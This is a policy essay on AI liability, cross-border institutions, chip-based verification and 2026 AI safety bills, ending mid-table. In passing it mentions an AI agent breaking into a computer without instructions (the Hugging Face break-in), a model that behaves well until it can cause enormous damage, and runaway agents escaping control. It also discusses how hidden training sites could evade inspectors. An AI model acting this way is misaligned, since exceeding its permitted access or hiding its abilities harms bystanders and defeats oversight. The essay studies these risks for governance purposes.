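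San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the first 12 California suits and paused most activity in them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raine family opposed it. By December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Handling the suits together should save time overall and prevent contradictory rulings, but it delayed the families who had sued first.

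If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in 20 months. Courts are also judging products that have already been withdrawn from consumer use. Bowen Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days. OpenAI removed that model from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. A verdict could still influence later models, since every developer would learn from it what a court considers careless.

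### The company that cannot pay

Even a fast and perfectly accurate court could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, which gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm.

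In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) concluded that a company unable to pay in full for the harm it might cause takes too many risks and spends too little on reducing them. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

He also found that negligence can work better here than strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose the developer could halve the danger, to 0.5%, by spending $800 million. Society would gain $5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment would fall only from $1 billion to $500 million, so it would not take the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing, so spending $800 million would save it the whole $1 billion. This requires a court that can recognise reasonable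 care. The developer would still reject a $2 billion precaution under either rule, even though it would be well worth it for society.

Even the largest developers might be unable to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, because their market value would collapse after it. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The article also relays a report that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it impossible to cancel. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its infrastructure suppliers would compete with the victims for the remaining assets.

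### How nuclear operators share the bill

Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million that builds a reactor capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. Congress had faced that problem in 1957, when it wanted private companies to build reactors, and passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures.

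| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The operator's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared industry layer | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

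The companies owe nothing beyond the total of about $16 billion. Under the Act, the operator's cover pays for anyone legally responsible, including the firm that designed a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out whom to pursue. After a serious accident, operators also give up some of their usual defences, including the argument that they were careful.

The scheme worked well after the accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

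Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators pay nothing to insure against damage above it. They are right in principle, although the size of the subsidy is disputed. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor each year, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. That estimate depends on how likely a very large accident is, which nobody knows well. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American fund.

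The shared layer also charges careful and careless operators alike, because every large reactor owes an equal share (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This gives operators a reason to police one another, as they do through INPO, but does little to reward a company for its own care.

AI developers could set up a similar fund. With only five members, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear layer, or $20 billion for the fund to reach $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering a cap on liability to encourage developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. That seems a poor bargain for frontier AI, because a cap has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of assets. Reactor operators also accepted their cap alongside a regulator that can shut them down. Congress could create the fund without capping liability.

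### Strict liability and an AI system's own acts

Strict liability already applies in the United States to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If it were extended to frontier AI, victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, but they would still have to prove causation. Shavell's result also means that a developer unable to pay full damages might take less care than under negligence. The usual objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while capturing only part of the benefit, so they might withhold useful models. Congress could limit that effect by applying strict liability only to catastrophic harms.

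An AI agent that breaks into a computer without instructions raises a different problem, because there may be no one who intended the act or was plainly careless. The law already makes employers pay, in a similar situation, for most wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have treated AI developers much the same way. If a model did something that would be a legal wrong for a person, and its user had neither intended nor foreseen it, the developer would have had to compensate bystanders. The bill did not pass that year.

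Since January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though victims still have to prove the rest of their case. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but a revised EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The employer comparison works best when the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in. When a customer has given the agent new tools and removed some of its limits, the customer may be better able to prevent the harm. Courts already divide damages between defendants and could do so here.

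### Damages for a near miss

Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, has proposed a way to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, since they may be unable to pay afterwards. When a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages based on the harm the disaster would have caused.

Suppose a model does $10 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 failures of that kind would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm per failure is $1 billion, so the developer would owe $1 billion, which it can afford, on top of the $10 million. If developers paid the additional $1 billion after every such failure, they would on average have paid about $1 trillion by the time a catastrophe happened, and would have had a reason to prevent it all along.

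This is the most direct answer yet to Shavell's problem, but American law would make it hard to adopt. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation. Someone would also have to estimate the probability, which the example puts at one in 1,000. If it were actually one in 100,000, the right award would be $10 million.

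The proposal also depends on small failures happening before large ones. If a model behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage, its developer would pay nothing beforehand. And a company facing a $1 billion penalty for a near miss would try hard to keep it secret, which would undermine the kind of reporting that made aviation safer. Congress could reduce the penalty for companies that report failures promptly.

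### What insurers will cover

Another proposal would make developers buy insurance. Full cover for the $1 trillion danger described above would cost about $10 billion a year. If the insurer could verify a precaution that halved the risk, the premium would fall to $5 billion, and the developer would gain by taking the precaution if it cost less than $5 billion a year. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance could make things worse if the insurer couldn't check, because the developer would pay the same premium with or without the precaution and would no longer have its own assets at stake. Compulsory insurance therefore needs the same kind of inspection as a regulator would carry out.

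No insurer could sell that policy anyway. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1 trillion in capital, and they need it to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. They also set prices for those risks using records of past losses, and they lack such records for the risks this policy would cover.

Insurers have so far moved away from covering AI risks in their ordinary policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording, drafted by the data company Verisk, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. Since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has also required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks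 by states.

Specialist insurers sell cover for smaller AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer costly wrong information. One American start-up, AIUC, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit of their safeguards, which provides the link between premiums and precautions that Shavell's analysis requires. The amounts insured are small compared with the worst possible losses. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, enough to pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the cover was much smaller.

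### Where lawsuits are most useful

Courts are well suited to cases like Wan's, which have an identifiable victim, a complete record of the conversation, and a defendant that can afford to pay. A series of verdicts against such defendants would probably make chatbots safer for vulnerable users, and the precedents on duty and design would apply to other AI harms.

Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose documents. Before trial, the families can demand OpenAI's internal safety tests, its red-teaming records and its employees' messages about known risks. Outside evaluators such as METR cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, so a plaintiff's lawyer may learn things they cannot. Chambers notes that a company can face this scrutiny even if it wins the case. But the public benefits only if the documents are released, and a private settlement can keep them sealed. In its 1998 settlement, Minnesota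 made the tobacco companies publish millions of pages of internal records. The state attorneys general now suing AI companies could demand the same.

Most of what courts, liability and insurance can do would come too late in a catastrophe. Victims might spend years proving which model an attacker had used, and then have only a bankrupt company's assets to divide. Against such dangers, societies have to rely mainly on limits, approval and the power to stop a model.

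But Shavell points out that under regulation alone, a company does not pay for the harm it causes while following the safety rules, so it still takes on too much risk. Developers will probably ask for protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting regulation, a trade that California's SB 813 would have offered. Congress should refuse, because a developer that has met every requirement can still be the party best able to prevent the next accident.

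## Institutions that reach across borders

Congress can refuse that trade only to companies subject to American law. A model trained abroad could help attackers or escape control just as easily, so each country has an interest in how the others manage AI. Nobody can force a powerful state to accept inspections or common rules, but most states accept them in aviation, nuclear power and medicines because they get something in return.

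### What states get in return

In aviation, countries that meet shared safety standards get access to other countries' airspace. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if these meet the minimum standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. It can't close a country's airspace, but its members can act on its findings.

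In early 2015, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found serious failings in how Thailand supervised its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States did the same that December. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the US restriction lasted until 2025. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that future rules might similarly limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly.

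The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can only advise on reactor safety. It sends experts to review a plant when a government invites them, but the government can ignore their advice. The agency does have authority over nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must let inspectors check their records, measure their stocks and install cameras. The inspectors look for losses as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Treaty members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a country that refuses these inspections. Countries accept inspections to get fuel and technology, and to be sure that their neighbours aren't building weapons.

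Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because Iraq hid much of it at undeclared sites. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty doesn't require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. An AI agency would therefore have to ask the two leading AI powers to accept inspections that they never had to accept from the IAEA. The United States did accept Soviet inspectors at its missile bases under a 1987 treaty, but China has no comparable experience.

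Drug regulators cooperate mainly to save work. In 1990 regulators and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan began to agree on the evidence a new drug needs for approval, and China's regulator joined them in 2017. A company can now send much the same application to all of them. American and European regulators also rely on each other's factory inspections, and many smaller countries base their approvals on another regulator's review. Each country keeps the right to refuse a drug.

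AI regulators could copy this arrangement soonest. They could agree on test methods and accept one another's results, so that developers don't have to repeat the same tests in each country. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending existing accreditation networks to AI and predicts that certified systems will get easier access to foreign markets. But avoiding repeated tests gives a country no reason to reveal a dangerous project it wants to hide.

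### Four institutions built on access to chips

Advanced AI chips could give countries a stronger reason to cooperate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that use access to them as the main incentive:

1. Domestic regulation. Developers would report very large training runs in advance, protect their models against theft and submit to independent tests. Regulators might later have to approve a run before it starts.
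2. An international AI agency. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, check compliance and help its members use the technology.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless the agency had found it compliant.
4. An allied development partnership. The United States, its allies and leading companies would pool their money and train the most advanced models together, much as several countries share the cost of the F-35 fighter.

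Under the chip agreement, the agency's findings would determine who could buy chips, so countries would have a reason to cooperate with it. A country couldn't get around this by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years. Few governments would have to take part in the export ban, because production depends on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the special memory they need.

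The allied partnership is the hardest part to achieve, and the other three parts don't depend on it. Belfield thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than a purely private or national project, but less feasible than either.

China is the plan's largest problem. Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, partly because of mutual suspicion over espionage and chip controls. One objection is that this would antagonise China. The reply is that American export controls already deny China the best chips, whereas the agreement would offer a way to get them. That offer may be losing its value. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, but in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that China had ordered few while it builds its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind, according to The Straits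 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China catches up, threatening to withhold chips will no longer influence it.

### Access to customers

Governments could also use access to their markets to influence foreign developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body whose tests would eventually become compulsory for any frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever its developer is based. Chinese companies would then have to pass the tests to serve American customers.

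TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how such a body would compel Chinese developers to take part. A company that gives away its model's weights doesn't depend on American sales, and market access gives no leverage over a secret government project. The threat of exclusion also has to be real. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, says international standards for banking and against money laundering worked because ignoring them was costly.

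A body run from Washington might also seem illegitimate to countries that use AI but don't build it. Thailand had a vote in ICAO, the organisation that later criticised it. No African government would have a say in the body that Hassabis describes, even though that body would affect which models reach African users.

### What inspectors could verify now

To enforce an agreement based on chips, inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones and know what people were doing with them. New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and a public catalogue of the largest data centres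 covered only 15% of the total.

The table below shows their findings on what outsiders can see, alongside a rough calculation of how long a hidden site would take to train a model. It counts chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents and assumes each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Chips at the site | What outsiders can see | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
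|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, which satellites can usually spot | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could probably detect most secret attempts to exceed it, because a site small enough to escape satellites would need years to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets a limit of 10²⁴, which would be much harder to enforce because a few hundred chips could exceed it within months.

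The satellite evidence comes from a single study, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 chips) and missed all four below that size. A government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 chips or more. It could also split a training run among several small sites. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might find some of these sites, but nobody outside government knows how many they would find.

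Inspectors could begin work at declared data centres immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Power meters can show that a site is busy, but not what it is doing. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds no systematic test of it against an operator who disguises the work.

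A trusted server could soon check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because light travels only 600 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. This depends on keeping the chip's secret key safe, since someone who stole the key could reply from elsewhere.

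The most useful tools for a treaty are the least developed. They include chips that count their own operations and cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, the counters would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

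Until then, inspectors would have to use cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the data that flows in and out of each small group of chips. The chips could still run models for users but could not easily join a large training run. The draft treaty would require switching off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, which gives a country that wants to keep using its chips a reason to admit inspectors.

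Foreign examiners can't establish whether a model is safe by counting chips and operations. They would have to test the model itself, and would need proof that it was the same one its developer was using.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to verify anything. In September Trump and Xi set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

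Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

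The incident channel is the most practical result so far. When OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach, the message sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. A similar delay between two nuclear powers could be far more dangerous, because one of them might mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. The channel will help only if both sides know which incidents to report and have someone ready to answer.

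At the G7 summit in June, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding outcome. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum soon afterwards. In September, Canada suggested a board modelled on the one that monitors the global financial system, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

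France, which chairs the G7 this year, wanted a group to test frontier models and share information about incidents. The United States refused to join the other six members in a statement supporting the idea. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). France intends to try again in December. It has also signed a declaration with five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promise to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

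Two existing bodies could supply expertise. National AI institutes, including those of Britain, Japan and the United States, formed a network in 2024 and have tested models together, but the network can't demand access to models. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise the evidence for governments. The panel makes no rules, and the United States voted against appointing its 40 members. Its reports could still help governments agree on how serious the danger is, which would make negotiations easier.

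### Are chips enough like uranium?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that a model is software, so a thief can copy it endlessly, whereas someone who steals plutonium has only what they took. Belfield replies that training a frontier model still requires enormous physical equipment, which inspectors can monitor. This is a good reply about training, but it doesn't help after a theft, so an agreement on chips would also need strict rules on protecting models. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing its models.

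Chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium, and in some ways they are easier to control, because fewer companies can make them. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, roughly the pace researchers have estimated for language models, a dangerous ability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 chips, but 120 would fit in a couple of shipping containers. Chip monitoring can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it for good.

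Data centres also do far more ordinary business than uranium enrichment plants, so inspections could expose many companies' secrets. For this reason, American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest sites and checking a random sample of chips for tampering, without looking at what customers are doing with them.

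The nuclear inspection system also took a long time to build. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after the agency was founded in 1957. Governments can't expect to have that long with AI, which is a reason to start with visits and cameras instead of waiting for better chips.

### Would restraint just move AI development elsewhere?

A developer that dislikes one country's rules might move to another. Shipowners have long done this by registering their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia. Other governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports, where they can detain any that fail. European authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982. An AI developer that moved would likewise still want customers in the large markets it had left. It would also have to replace data centres worth billions of dollars and persuade its staff to follow.

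Rivals already working in other countries are a more serious concern. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Its estimates of the lag for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, fell from about a year in 2024 to about three months in late 2025. TechCentral reported in July that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were closing in on the frontier.

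Some rules would shrink the United States' lead over China more than others. Suppose the lead is seven months and China keeps its present pace. A 30-day review of every American release would cut the lead to six months, where it would stay. A rule that slowed American progress by a tenth would erase the lead in almost six years, while one that halved the pace would erase it in 14 months. These figures probably overstate the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would progress more slowly if the Americans did. They understate it if Chinese developers are already less than seven months behind.

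Even a short lead is useful for safety. If American developers find a dangerous cyber ability in their models several months before anyone publishes an open model with the same ability, hospitals and power companies have those months to fix their software. Domestic restraint can't prevent the open model's release, but the government can use the time to prepare.

The relocation argument is therefore weak against reviews lasting weeks but much stronger against a halt lasting years. A long halt would need China's agreement, and neither country could yet be sure that the other wasn't continuing at a small or well-hidden site.

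## The proposals of 2026 compared

Most of the 2026 plans for American AI law would let the government delay or block an individual dangerous model, but few would halt development for years. CSIS also finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The plans differ mainly over who tests a model, who decides whether it is safe enough, and how early anyone outside the company can intervene.

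### What the EU can already do

In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Act's strictest duties apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce its dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

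Developers do most of the testing themselves and need no approval before a release. But the Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, examine the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

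The Commission's weakness is that its officials may have no chance to object to a model until people are already using it, because companies that signed the code of practice can send in their safety report as late as the day of release.

### What AI companies propose

Anthropic has put forward three versions of a federal law in six months. Its June framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it publicly. A government agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model in use. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict the existing model.

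In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework. The framework allowed for a lighter approach at first but did not require a danger to be imminent.

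Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stricter outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe its five rules:

- A company would assess the risks before it trained an advanced model or used one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
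- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- The government could stop the training or use of a model if its abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

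The waiting period could slow AI progress considerably. Suppose a company builds a new model every six months and needs each one to begin work on the next. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. At that pace, a seven-month lead over China would disappear in about 21 months. The real effect should be smaller, because the company could keep using older models during the wait. Amodei pairs the rule with tighter limits on China's access to chips, partly to protect that lead.

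Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would leave testing to a standards body that the industry pays for. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering something similar in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers have to join it and pay its costs, and it can fine them or expel them from the business.

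This arrangement could pay AI testers well without waiting for Congress to fund them. But FINRA's own reviewers concluded in 2009 that it had missed warnings about a multibillion-dollar fraud by the financier Allen Stanford. An AI version would also have very few members. If five companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget, so membership would have to be compulsory and the fees set by law.

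OpenAI's federal blueprint relies on evaluations, private assessors and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this condition would have force only if CAISI, the government's testing centre, could keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint would also build a private assessment industry from nothing, although government testers might be faster and more independent with only about five companies to examine. OpenAI accepts that developers should be liable for severe harm, without blanket protection from lawsuits, but the blueprint states this only as a principle and lawmakers would still have to write the standard.

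### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The act divides developers into three groups. Its financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
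| Large | Also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Follow a published safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously |

The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to state in each report what the company had kept from it. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict even though the company chooses them.

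The bill's definition of acceptable risk is a serious flaw. It requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model promised $500 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, the company could accept a nearly 5% chance of that catastrophe. The risk might also fall on people who don't share in the benefits.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Fines for breaking the reporting and transparency rules could reach $1 million a day.

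Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing system and say it would also rely on independent verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable when a model did something unintended that harmed a third party. The bill would also include civil penalties and due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Celeste Maloy of Utah is the bill's only Republican sponsor. The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text.

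Two other plans are more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. A court would struggle to apply that definition, since today's models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress itself would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more.

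### The designs against the seven tasks

The table compares the most detailed designs. "Unclear" marks points that the summaries of the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline leave open.

| Task | EU AI Act | Amodei's outline | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | Developer chooses it | Safeguards must keep up with abilities | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Unclear | Government safety standards |
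| Require proof | Developer's own assessment | Tests by outsiders | Verifier's reports, but no approval | Approval before release | Tests before internal use and release |
| Check independently | Commission may examine a model | Government or licensed testers | Verifier hired by the developer | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Learn from failure | Incident reports | Unclear | Incident reports | Unclear | Incident reports |
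| Stop what is dangerous | Restriction or withdrawal in the EU | Training or use | Development, if danger is imminent | Release | Release, plus emergency halts |
| Make the risk-maker pay | Fines and separate liability law | Existing liability | Fines and existing liability | Unclear | Fines and new liability |
| Reach across borders | Covers foreign companies that sell in the EU | Chip controls aimed at China | Covers foreign companies in American commerce | Unclear | Unclear |

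The SAFE AI Act covers the most tasks, but the quality of government standards depends on the people who write them, and the bill would leave that work to CAISI, which is already short of staff. None of the five designs sets a numerical limit on risk. Incident reports are also a poor substitute for an investigation board, because a company can report what happened without knowing why.

The proposals are weakest in the international row, since none of these laws would let inspectors into a secret project abroad. Amodei's chip controls might slow such a project without making it safer.

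### Rules for models or rules for companies

In 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued that frontier rules should apply to companies based on features such as their spending on AI research, rather than to models above a computing threshold. Developers now greatly improve models after the first stage of training and by letting them work longer on each problem, so the computing power behind a model is a poor measure of what it can do. Many dangers also depend on a company's conduct, such as how well it guards against theft and what it lets its models do internally. A rule based on spending would cover both the models and this conduct, and would exempt start-ups.

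A spending threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous by modifying a model whose weights another developer had published. A computing threshold would often miss that company too. A regulator would need the power to bring a developer under the rules after testing showed a dangerous ability, however little the model had cost. The EU already has a similar power.

Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act combine both approaches, but they differ in which companies they cover. Anthropic's framework would cover a company above its computing threshold that has either high AI revenue or high research spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers require both. Under the Act, a company that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would not have to hire an auditor or a verifier, even if it used its models to build better ones. Congress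 could close this gap by requiring either condition instead of both.

The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds, which spares smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but not lower them. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That would be far below the bill's threshold but just above Anthropic's.

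### One dangerous model under five designs

Suppose a company with $20 billion a year in revenue finishes training a model and starts using it to write code. A week later, on day 1, its staff discover that the model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid's control systems. The model has not attacked anything, and the company plans to release it on day 90. The table assumes that each design is fully in force and that the company follows the rules.

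| Design | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
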